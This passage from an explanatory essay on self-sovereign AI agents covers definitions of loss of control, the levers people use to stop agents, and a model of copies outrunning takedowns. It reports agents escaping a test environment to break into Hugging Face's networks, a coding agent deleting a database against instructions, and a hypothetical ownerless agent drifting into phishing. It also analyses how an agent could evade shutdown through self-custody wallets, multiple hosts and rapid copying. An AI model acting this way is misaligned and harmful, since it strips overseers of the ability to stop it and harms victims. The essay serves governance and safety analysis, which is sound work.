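# Self-sovereign AI agents: how human control could be lost, and what governing them requires

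## What a self-sovereign AI agent is

A self-sovereign AI agent is an AI system that pays for the computers it runs on, can copy or move itself to other computers, and keeps operating without an owner. Blockchain developers use the word "self-sovereign" for software that holds its own money. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a working definition of such an agent and said they knew of no system that fully met it, though several projects had built parts of one. Such agents would be hard to govern because almost every existing way to stop a misbehaving program depends on a person or company that owns it, hosts it or pays for it.

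### Basic terms

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds to its definition that the agent does this "with little to no human oversight". The model's core is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. That hardware and the time on it are usually called compute, which costs money for as long as the agent runs. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers this good luck because it is the only limit on copying that comes from the technology itself.

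Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. An agent that uses an open-weight model can copy the model to a new machine along with its own program, memory and passwords. If it buys outputs from a closed model instead, it can copy everything but the model, and it still depends on the seller.

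A digital wallet is software for paying in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin. Each wallet has a private key, a secret number that authorises payments. Anyone who knows this number can spend the money without a bank checking their identity. Holding the key oneself, rather than leaving it with a company, is called self-custody, and a program can do this just as a person can.

### The four properties

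Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a long-lived AI system that acts through digital interfaces and keeps itself running without ongoing human involvement, finding and budgeting the resources it needs. They divide this definition into four properties.

Operational independence means that an agent does its work, including using tools and online services, without real-time human supervision. Many agents already do this. Qu and colleagues cite the Anthropic agents that wrote a 100,000-line C compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with very little guidance. Anthropic ran that project, so the agents still had a sponsor throughout.

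Resource autonomy means that the agent can obtain, manage and spend enough money or computing credit to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a simple version called EternalSeedBox, a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos over the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent. Each server holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, its program checks how many days of rent remain and buys more if there are fewer than thirty. If there is money to spare, it rents another server, installs its own code there, and passes on 40% of the Bitcoin that remains after costs. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran this code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of the marketplace that rents out the servers. Starting with a single payment of €10,000, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money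 on day 153. It could spend without help but had no income, which resource autonomy also requires.

Persistence means that the agent can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. In a longer EternalSeedBox run with simulated income, the fleet kept between 40 and 80 servers alive over 510 days without depending on any particular one, as 268 servers started up and 190 expired. A server with less than two days of rent left would send its remaining Bitcoin to the richest server it could find, then expire. The design's weakness is that every server comes through the same marketplace, SporeStack, whose managers could refuse the business.

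Adaptive capability means that the agent changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep working when its surroundings change, such as when a website changes its rules. EternalSeedBox has almost no adaptive capability. Its servers follow fixed rules and use no language model, so it is ordinary software rather than an AI agent. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program for running agents on a language model, comes closer. An automaton can edit its own source code and install new tools while it runs. When its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. It stops when the balance reaches zero.

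None of the four properties concerns the agent's goals. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that keep the top-level goal their developer gave them, such as earning steady revenue, and change only how they pursue it. In Hyperdimensional, Ball describes operational independence as a system's ability to decide what it wants to do, which is a much stronger condition than Qu and colleagues set. Neither account requires consciousness.

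Sovereignty in this sense also differs from autonomy, and it comes in degrees. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask who can decisively intervene when an agent has to be stopped. An agent is autonomous to the extent that it works without continuous human direction, and sovereign to the extent that no single outside party can end it. Its sovereignty depends mostly on where it runs and who holds its keys, and hardly at all on how capable its model is. A very capable agent on a commercial cloud has little sovereignty, because the cloud company can delete it, while a crude program with rigid rules could have a lot. Conway Research describes its Automaton agents as "sovereign", but by this test they fall short, because they run on Conway Cloud, the project's own service, and whoever operates that service could switch them off.

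### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

A rogue agent acts against what its developer or operator authorised. People often confuse being rogue with being sovereign because the agent they fear is both, but an agent can be either one without the other.

In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents went rogue but did not become self-sovereign. According to Ball's account in Hyperdimensional, they exploited vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal testing environment to reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face's networks. No human knew of this or had approved it. But the agents did not copy their weights off OpenAI's computers or try to find replacement compute, so as a last resort someone could have physically cut the power to the machines.

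EternalSeedBox is nearly the opposite. It shares only works under Creative Commons licences, pays its server rent, and does what its designers intended, with no operator after the first server. Dogariu and Pouwelse have kept some control for the experimental stage. Every server checks a public code repository once a minute and installs whatever is there, so a single change would reprogram the whole fleet. They plan to replace this with voting on changes.

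| | Someone can switch it off | No single party can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts as authorised** | The agents that wrote Anthropic's compiler | Hypothetical: a live EternalSeedBox whose designers had given up their levers and which rented through several independent marketplaces, not SporeStack alone |
| **Acts against authorisation** | The agents that entered Hugging Face's networks | Hypothetical: an ownerless agent, released to do honest work, that turns to phishing |

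The hypothetical comes from Qu and colleagues' argument about incentives, with no observed case behind it. An agent that must earn money to keep running, and that adjusts its methods to whatever brings in money, may find that illegal work pays better than legal work. It could then drift into crime even though nobody released it for that purpose. Qu and colleagues expect alignment training (training a model to act within human intentions and values) to make this less likely but not to rule it out.

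An ownerless agent released to commit fraud does not fit the table. It breaks the law but does what its author authorised, so it is not rogue in the strict sense. Ball sorts ownerless agents by whether they obey the law, and would call this one rogue. The two tests usually agree. When they disagree, as they do here, a court could still punish the human author, whereas there may be nobody who intended the harm if an agent drifts from what its author authorised.

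### The ordinary means of control

People now control agents in four main ways, and a self-sovereign agent would weaken each of them.

The bluntest way to stop an agent is to switch off the machine it runs on. A developer can do this on its own hardware, and a cloud company can terminate any server it rents out, whatever the agent on it is doing and however much money it has. This doesn't work if the agent has copies on other companies' servers. Hu and Rong also emphasize trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. These protect an agent's keys and prevent anyone from secretly changing its code. The operator can still switch off the machine, however, so the agent would need another machine to keep running.

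Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords, accounts and access keys an agent uses to reach other services. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet and a large following, depended on an account that the social network X could have suspended at any time. Revocation doesn't work when the agent can easily get new credentials. When it first starts, an automaton gets its own access key by signing a message with its wallet, and Conway Cloud does not ask for a human account.

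Cutting off money works on any agent whose bills a sponsor pays, or whose funds sit in a bank that can freeze them. With self-custody, no bank holds the funds. Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the payment protocol, but they also propose that authorities should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds. Those two statements are hard to reconcile unless the authorities act on someone else, such as a business that accepts the agent's payments or a person who also holds the key. Early agents may well share their keys with such a person, since Qu and colleagues expect developers who want a profit to favour shared wallets, which the developers can empty.

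Suing the owner works indirectly, because a court order to stop the agent makes a person use one of the other three levers. Courts generally attribute the acts of AI software to its developers, deployers or operators. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit go ahead against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Nobody can sue or fine the agent itself because it is not a legal person, so if it has no owner, the plaintiff has no defendant. Hu and Rong point out that even if a court punishes the person who launched an agent, the agent may carry on. Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, like that of a corporation, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. They also note the objection that people would use the agents to shield themselves from liability.

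Qu and colleagues divide the loss of these levers into four levels. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and money, and ending the process or revoking the credentials stops the agent. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs, so cutting off a sponsor's money no longer works, but its host can still shut it down. A Level 3 agent can start copies of itself elsewhere, so stopping it requires taking copies down faster than it makes new ones. A Level 4 agent also changes its tactics in response to attempts to stop it. Real systems don't have to gain these abilities in this order. In the €10,000 run, EternalSeedBox was copying itself across dozens of servers before it had earned anything, and a thief's agent could do the same with stolen funds.

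### Governance capacity

Governance capacity is the ability of states, companies and other bodies to see what agents do, to attribute it to someone, and to restrict or stop it. These abilities can fail separately. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know what they were doing. A live EternalSeedBox that did not depend on a single marketplace would be hard to shut down but easy to watch, because each server broadcasts its internet address, Bitcoin balance and remaining days of rent to anyone who joins the network. Attribution could also fail, since a Bitcoin address does not name the person behind it.

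Casper and colleagues recommend ten principles for managing agents, including traceable identity, which helps attribute an agent's actions, and interruptibility, which helps stop the agent. Ball goes further in Hyperdimensional, arguing that governing AI "in any meaningful sense" depends on a system for identifying agents and their users.

Governance capacity is there to prevent loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the term only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that merely disobeys falls far short of this definition, as does a lawful fleet of servers with no owner. How could people lose control of AI agents in this sense, and what would institutions need to prevent it?

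## What counts as a loss-of-control event

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* takes its definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. This definition is narrower than most. The broadest definitions count any case in which an AI system disobeys people. The choice of definition matters because California and the European Union now place duties on AI developers that depend on the term.

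*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of loss of control. It was written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The comparison showed no consensus, and definitions from older industries were little help. In car safety, loss of control can mean that a vehicle leaves the path its driver intended. In cybersecurity, it can mean that someone has accessed personal data without permission.

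### Five definitions

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this leaves open whether the term covers cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 definition includes those cases, because it requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

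The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out what developers should do under the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. This category covers the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they could regain it. Read literally, this definition includes a model that cheats on a test, since its user could not reliably direct it to do the task. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this. Under the Code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the supply chain. A model that cheats on a test hardly meets these conditions.

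In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" consequences. The definition does not require a catastrophe to have happened.

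The broadest of the five is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy assess how likely such scenarios are. An AI system would meet the definition if it did any one of seven things:

- behaved contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviated from rules set by its designers or operators;
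- altered its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operated beyond its intended scope;
- pursued goals other than the intended ones;
- subverted oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaved unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

A chatbot that answers in French after a user asks for English meets the first condition. The bill's closing words about harm to humanity are attached to the last item, so the plainer reading is that the other six require no harm. The drafters may have wanted those words to apply to the whole list, which would then cover far less.

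### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions differ most on recovery. Both editions of the Safety Report exclude anything that people can easily put right, whereas the EU Code and the bill do not mention recovery. A definition that depends on recovery is harder to apply during an event, because someone has to estimate, before anyone has tried, how difficult the system would be to stop.

Researchers also differ on how capable a system must be for its escape from human control to count as "loss of control". Some reserve the term for systems more intelligent than humans, or for superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The choice of threshold matters for self-sovereign agents because how hard they are to stop depends little on how capable they are. Even the phrase "general-purpose AI", which both the Safety Report and Somani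 and colleagues use, would exclude EternalSeedBox, the server fleet that runs on fixed rules.

Either an AI system or the people who built it may intend a loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, which need no such intent. For example, agents might trade with each other too fast for people to intervene, or a society might depend on AI for so long that it could no longer decide to switch it off. The UK's House of Lords Library notes that people might also design a system to be hard to control, either to cause harm or to protect it from interference. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) studies only losses that no human intended, which excludes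 most self-sovereign agents, whose designers give up control on purpose.

Somani and colleagues include harm, or at least possible harm, in their definition. A 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai also included it, referring to "catastrophic and existential risks". The Safety Report's definition does not mention harm, but Gruetzemacher treats it as limited to catastrophic and existential risks, presumably because he finds it hard to imagine a harmless case in which control would be so difficult to regain.

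Oversight means that people can see and judge what a system does, and control means that they can change what it does. Some definitions refer to oversight and others to control, as though the two were interchangeable. OpenAI had control without oversight in the Hugging Face incident, and people might be able to oversee a live EternalSeedBox but not control it.

Definitions also differ on whose control matters. The Safety Report uses the phrase "anyone's control". For Uuk and colleagues, control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, refers instead to the human operator, who can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. If a thief steals a model's weights and runs them at home, the developer has lost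 control of that copy, but the thief controls it, so the theft is not a loss of control by the Safety Report's definition.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) trace part of the confusion to a change in how the field treats loss of control. Earlier writers treated it as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either had or had not crossed. More recent ones treat it as a matter of degree, which varies with how severe the event is and how quickly it unfolds. People might lose influence over an institution gradually, over years, without any single event that could be called a loss of control.

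### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues studied the outcomes researchers describe when they write about losing control, because they decided that another definition would not help much. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and kept the passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions: the EU Code's, the bill's, the 2025 Safety Report's or the similar one in the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The other eight are two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

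They then plotted the 12 scenarios on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves stopping the AI system from doing more and also halting whatever it has already set off. Repairing the damage afterwards is a separate matter. Both axes use money as a stand-in and run from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for a cost of $550 trillion. The scale is logarithmic:

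score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold rise in cost therefore adds about 6.8 points. Stix and colleagues divided the graph into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. Their examples are a coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions and a shopping agent that bought something without asking.
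- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, or about 62 on the scale. They took the figure from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, so they could have set the boundary much lower. That would not have changed how any of their scenarios were classified, since the cheapest cost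 $30 billion. There is no agreed dollar figure for the upper boundary, existential catastrophe, and they drew it only as an illustration.

Apollo's use of "strict" can confuse readers who move between these documents. The 2026 Safety Report's definition is strict in the ordinary sense, but it includes any case where regaining control is extremely costly, even if nobody dies, so it overlaps heavily with Apollo's bounded degree.

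Stix and colleagues conclude from the graph that deviations are not loss of control, because no concrete scenario in the literature falls below the threshold. This is weak evidence, since people who write detailed scenarios about AI tend to choose disasters over small losses, such as an agent costing a firm $10,000. The argument from the EU Code's market-impact test is better, though it applies only to the Code. Requiring a cost estimate also skews the sample, as Stix and colleagues partly acknowledge. The cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate, while they left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcome is too uncertain.

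A more serious problem is that they had no separate data on persistence. They used the same cost estimate for both axes, so each scenario's persistence score equals its severity score, and all 12 lie along a diagonal. The graph therefore has no example of an event that does little damage but is almost impossible to stop, such as a well-behaved self-sovereign agent.

### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took their approach from intelligence agencies, which keep lists of signs that a threat is growing. They propose seven indicators of loss of control: scheming (secretly pursuing unintended goals), manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal learned in training, and a gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Five warning levels, above a baseline of zero, depend on where the indicators appear and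 how often:

- **Level 0:** Nobody has observed any indicator.
- **Level 1:** Indicators appear only in research and controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** Incidents show a consistent pattern across different products or uses, two or more indicators appear together, or behaviour that was once sporadic becomes more frequent or sophisticated.
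- **Level 4:** Incidents are widespread, with three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. Systems that can operate outside their intended limits while undermining safety mechanisms also belong here.
- **Level 5:** Control has broken down, including containment. Corrective measures do not work, and people suffer harm on a large scale.

The scale also marks a point after which people can return systems to a safe state only by destructive means. Before that point, ordinary safety mechanisms can still work if people act in time.

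These levels rate the general situation, as a terrorism threat level does for a country, so a single event does not have a level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies today, but their evidence rules out the lowest two because they report indicators in deployed products as well as in experiments. How much higher the level should be depends on whether Level 4 requires every item on its list or only one, which is ambiguous. If one is enough, a single incident with measurable harm would trigger Level 4, while requiring all of them would be a far stricter test.

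Some of the indicators are also very easy to meet. One documented example is AI-written code with security flaws, which appeared in about 12% of more than 7,700 files in one analysis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues class this as the pursuit of a wrong goal, because the model has learned to complete code rather than to write secure code. That may be true, but careless human programmers produce the same flaws, and such flaws are weak evidence about whether anyone could stop the model.

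### Definitions built from conditions

In 2026, Jess Whittlestone and Hobbs, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, proposed a definition based on the conditions that make loss of control possible. Gruetzemacher lists these as misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. A misaligned system pursues goals that the people responsible for it did not intend. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down, so the dangerous condition is "incorrigibility", the word used in the title of Whittlestone and Hobbs's essay. Empowerment is how much the system can do in the world.

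This approach is useful because it separates disobedience from loss of control. Uuk and colleagues also separate the two, observing that people might still control an unaligned system if their safety measures were good enough. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in AI models, distinguishes loss of control from single instances of unsanctioned behaviour in tests. Loss of control would require an AI system to have both the ability to take control and the tendency to use that ability.

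*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) has a similar three-part scheme: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the evasion of monitoring. Evasion of monitoring is narrower than incorrigibility, because an agent can be fully monitored and still be impossible to correct.

Self-sovereign agents fit neither scheme very well. Corrigibility usually describes how a system is disposed to react when people try to change it. But an agent that would obey a shutdown command could still keep running because its designer threw away the only key that can authorize one. Both schemes also start from misalignment, but an ownerless agent may be doing what its designer wanted.

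### Four test cases

Four invented cases show how much depends on the choice of definition.

A company tells a coding agent to fix a bug and change nothing else. The agent deletes the customer database. Engineers stop the agent and restore the database from a backup the same afternoon.

*The test escape.* During a safety test, an agent breaks out of its sealed environment and reads files on another company's server. Its developer notices two days later and switches it off. The agent does not resist and has left no copies of itself behind.

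*The lawful agent.* An agent with no owner translates documents for small fees. It runs an open-weight model on servers rented from five hosting companies, and its designer has destroyed the only key that could change its code. Each company could delete the copy on its own machines, but the agent would keep running at the other four. It breaks no laws and harms nobody.

In the hypothetical case of the fraud agents, someone releases an agent to run an online shop. The agent switches to phishing because it makes more money, and copies itself to rented and hijacked computers faster than anyone can remove the copies. A year later there are thousands of copies, victims have lost $200 million, and neither the police nor the person who released the agent can stop them.

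| Definition | Database deletion | Test escape | Lawful agent | Fraud agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 | No | No | No: five companies offer a clear path | Yes |
| Safety Report, 2026 | No | No | No: stopping it would be fairly cheap | Yes, if clearing them out would be extremely costly |
| EU Code | Literally yes, but the impact is not systemic | Literally yes, but the impact is not systemic | Literally yes, but the impact is not systemic | Yes |
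| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | No, unless lives depended on the database | Depends on what the agent could have done outside | No | Yes, if the fraud could become catastrophic |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, plain reading | Yes | Yes | Probably not: it does what its designer intended | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues (Apollo) | Deviation | Deviation | No degree fits | Too cheap for bounded, too persistent for deviation |
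| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (warning levels) | Evidence for Level 2 | Evidence for Level 1 or 2 | No clear indicator | Evidence for Level 4 or above |
| Whittlestone and Hobbs, if all conditions must hold | No: people could correct it | No: it accepted shutdown | No: not misaligned | Yes |

The fraud agents are the only case that nearly every definition covers, but they do not fit any of Apollo's degrees well. The $200 million in losses they caused scores about 56, below the threshold for bounded loss of control, yet nobody can contain the agents. Either the damage will grow until it crosses the threshold, or the taxonomy needs a category for events that do less damage but cannot be contained.

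The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition is almost backwards for agents of this kind. On a plain reading, it covers the database deletion, even though an engineer fixed that in an afternoon. It probably misses the lawful agent, which nobody can redirect, because the definition is based on disobedience and an agent without an owner has no one to disobey. The EU Code does better here because its wording concerns what people are able to do. But it treats the loss of any one ability alike, so being unable to direct a model counts as much as being unable to shut it down.

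### Is control lost if nobody is harmed?

The lawful agent is the hardest of the four cases to classify. One argument for leaving it out is that nothing has gone wrong. Its designer gave up control deliberately, its customers get their translations, and the hosting companies get their rent. Another is that governments have limited attention, and Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control. An official who treated a translation service as an emergency would find it harder to get others to take the fraud agents seriously.

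Control is an ability, and people can lose it without being harmed straight away. A driver whose brakes fail on an empty road has lost control of the car before it hits anything. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) similarly defines loss of control as humans no longer having control over an AI system and its impacts, which does not require harm. If the designer gives up control willingly, everyone else has still lost it without having a say.

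Including harm in the definition could also delay the response. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that must earn its own income may drift into crime if crime pays better. If harm were part of the definition, people would recognise the loss of control only once there were victims, and by then the agent might have spread to thousands of machines. Stix and colleagues concede a related point when they call loss of control a creeping problem, in which nobody can say exactly when control was lost.

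Humanity has not lost control of the many forgotten programs running on servers that nobody has looked at for years, because someone could switch them off by the end of the day. The same is largely true of the lawful agent. Nobody is exercising control over it, but people can still regain control. Calling its five hosts might be enough to shut it down, provided the companies acted at about the same time and the agent could not find a sixth host first.

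Harm still matters indirectly. A hosting company has little reason to evict a lawful customer who pays on time, and a court would want grounds to order it, so the agent has some protection while it remains harmless. If it turned to fraud, the companies would have both the reason and the means to delete it. People's willingness to act can change quickly, unlike their ability to act, which may not come back once it is lost.

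People can lose control of an agent that does no harm, but they have not lost control just because an agent has no owner. Control depends on whether people can find and remove the agent's copies faster than it can pay for new ones. Suppose two agents do the same honest translation work, one on five known hosts and the other on machines that nobody can find. People have lost control only of the hidden one, although a customer could not tell them apart. The severity of any harm still matters for deciding how urgently to respond.

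## What an agent would need to keep itself running

To keep itself running, an agent has to earn enough to pay for the computers it runs on and start new copies faster than people shut down old ones. Qu and colleagues express each requirement as an inequality. They did not build or measure an agent, so they identify the quantities that matter but give little idea of their real values.

### Earning, copying and adapting

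The model has three loops, which run at the same time.

In the earning loop, an agent sells its work online, takes payment into a wallet it controls, and spends the money on servers and inference (running a trained model to get outputs). Qu and colleagues mention freelance projects, blogging and financial trading as possible sources of income. The agent also keeps a reserve for weeks when it earns too little to cover its expenses.

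Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that banks and card networks ask for identity documents, which an agent does not have. So it would need customers and suppliers that deal in cryptocurrency. Some suppliers already accept it. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), Venice.ai sells the outputs of open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Customers are harder to reach because many online platforms try to keep automated accounts out. In a March 2026 draft of their paper, Qu and colleagues listed identity checks and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop programs) among the main obstacles. They also warned that attackers could trick an agent into sending them its funds.

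The copying loop starts when the agent's savings pass a set amount. The agent then rents another server and sends over its code, settings, keys and memory. The new copy runs separately and can also earn, adapt and copy itself. Qu and colleagues call the resulting family of copies a lineage, which can survive even if no single copy lasts long.

In the adapting loop, the agent tracks its profits, failures and bans, and proposes changes to its tools or strategy. It tests each change in an isolated environment before adopting it, and reverses the change if results get worse. Qu and colleagues admit this is hard to do reliably, because an update that fixes one problem often breaks something that used to work. Such mistakes are more dangerous once the agent has copied itself, since a bad update that reaches every copy could end the whole lineage.

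In the model, an agent moves up through the four levels introduced earlier by gaining these loops one at a time.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sponsored tool | Carry out long tasks with accounts, compute and money from a sponsor | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding agent | Cover its own costs | Shut down its server, or close an account that depends on a verified identity |
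| 3. Copying agent | Start copies of itself on other servers | Remove copies faster than it starts new ones |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign agent | Change its methods when people try to stop it | No single point, but it still has to pay its bills and outrun takedowns |

Qu and colleagues say little about how to stop a Level 4 agent. But like agents at lower levels, it eventually runs out of compute if its customers leave or its suppliers refuse its money, however well it adapts.

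### The break-even condition

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its costs over the same period:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues cite the AI company MiniMax, which advertises its M2.5 model at about $1 an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous running. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent with those costs and earnings would have about $32 a week left for tools, hosting, fees and failed attempts.

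The $200 is very weak evidence. It comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, and Qu and colleagues cite no payment records or costs. It covers one week, and people are less likely to post about agents that earned nothing. The post dates from 2025 and M2.5 from 2026, so the agent that earned the money used a different model and had different running costs.

The $1 figure comes from the seller and may not fit an agent's work. It is based on the model writing 100 tokens (fragments of words) a second, but an agent also has to reread the history of its task at every step, and sellers charge for that too. MiniMax reports that M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens on coding tasks that took 22.8 minutes each. At $0.30 per million, the faster version's price for text it reads, that would cost about $2.80 an hour, or $467 a week. Discounts for rereading the same text could lower this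 a lot. VentureBeat reports a podcast host's estimate of $0.15 per task, which would be about $66 a week if the tasks were equally long. With $200 in weekly revenue, the agent could lose $267 a week or have $134 left over.

The main obstacle to an agent paying by card is the identity check, not transaction fees. Xu argues that agents need blockchain payments with much lower fees, because card processors charge a minimum of about $0.30 per payment, while a single model output might cost a tenth of a cent. But an agent could buy a week's credit for $168 in one payment, which would make the $0.30 fee trivial.

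Failed attempts could cost far more. Suppose a job pays $10 and each attempt uses $2 of compute. An agent that succeeds half the time spends $4 for each paid job. If it succeeds only one time in ten, it spends $20 and loses money no matter how much work it finds. Only tests on real paid work can show which success rate is more realistic.

An agent that breaks even on average can still go bankrupt. An agent saving $32 a week would need more than five weeks to set aside the $168 that one week without income would cost.

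### Who keeps the earnings of copies

Once an agent copies itself, someone has to decide where the copies' money goes. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- **Independent wallets:** Each copy keeps everything it earns. The developer gets nothing and has no financial hold over the copies.
- **A shared wallet:** All copies pay into and draw from one wallet that the developer set up. The developer can take the profits, and can also stop the copies by emptying the wallet.
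- **Dual wallets:** Each copy pays its bills from a private wallet. When the balance passes a threshold, it sends part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer, much like a tax.

Qu and colleagues expect shared and dual wallets to appear first, but only the shared wallet lets the developer stop the agents. With dual wallets, a developer could profit for years from agents that nobody can switch off. Investigators could at least follow the payments, since the developer presumably wants to spend the money eventually.

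An operator could also keep control of the compute. The essay *Asking agents to make money to survive* quotes a scenario in which an agent receives a million tokens for every $100 it deposits in the operator's Bitcoin wallet, and "dies" if it runs out. M2.5 costs $2.40 per million output tokens, so an operator using that model would keep more than 97% of each deposit. This agent would be under heavy pressure to earn, but it would not be self-sovereign, because the operator could stop it by withholding tokens.

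### Copying faster than takedowns

At Level 3, survival depends on a race between copying and removal:

copying rate > takedown rate

The copying rate includes only new copies that start up and can keep going. Qu and colleagues do not develop the condition further, but a birth–death process, a standard model for populations that grow and shrink one member at a time, shows more of its implications. The illustration below uses invented rates and is not from their paper.

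Suppose each running copy starts an average of 0.5 new copies a day, and people shut down copies at a rate of 0.4 per copy per day. A copy then lasts 2.5 days on average and makes 1.25 new ones in that time. If the lineage starts with N₀ copies, the expected number after t days is:

N(t) = N₀ × e^((0.5 − 0.4) × t)

This doubles about every 7 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.1).

A lineage that starts from one copy will still probably die out, because people may remove that copy before it has made another. Call the probability of dying out q. The first thing to happen is a takedown with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 4/9, which ends the lineage. Otherwise there are now two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So:

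q = 4/9 + (5/9) × q²

The solutions for q are 1 and 0.8, and the smaller one applies whenever copying is faster than takedown. In general, that solution is the takedown rate divided by the copying rate. A lineage that starts with ten copies dies out only if all ten lines do, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

The expected number of copies therefore averages two very different outcomes. Thirty days after starting from one copy, it is about 20, but about 79% of lineages have died out by then and the rest have an average of about 96 copies. Most releases would look like harmless failures, which could make people too relaxed about the next one.

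With the same numbers, defenders can make the lineage certain to die out eventually by cutting the average life of a copy from 2.5 days to 2 or less, without having to find every copy at once. The model also favours the agent by treating each takedown as independent. If all ten copies rent from one cloud company, or buy inference from one seller, a single decision by that company could remove them all.

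Money also limits the copying rate. A copy that earns $32 a week after expenses makes about $11 in its 2.5 days. To produce 1.25 new copies, it can spend at most about $9 on each, which pays for nine hours of inference at $1 an hour. Each new copy would have to find paying work within those nine hours. An agent on the blogger's income might cover its own bills for a long time and still be unable to sustain a line of copies.

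### When copies work together

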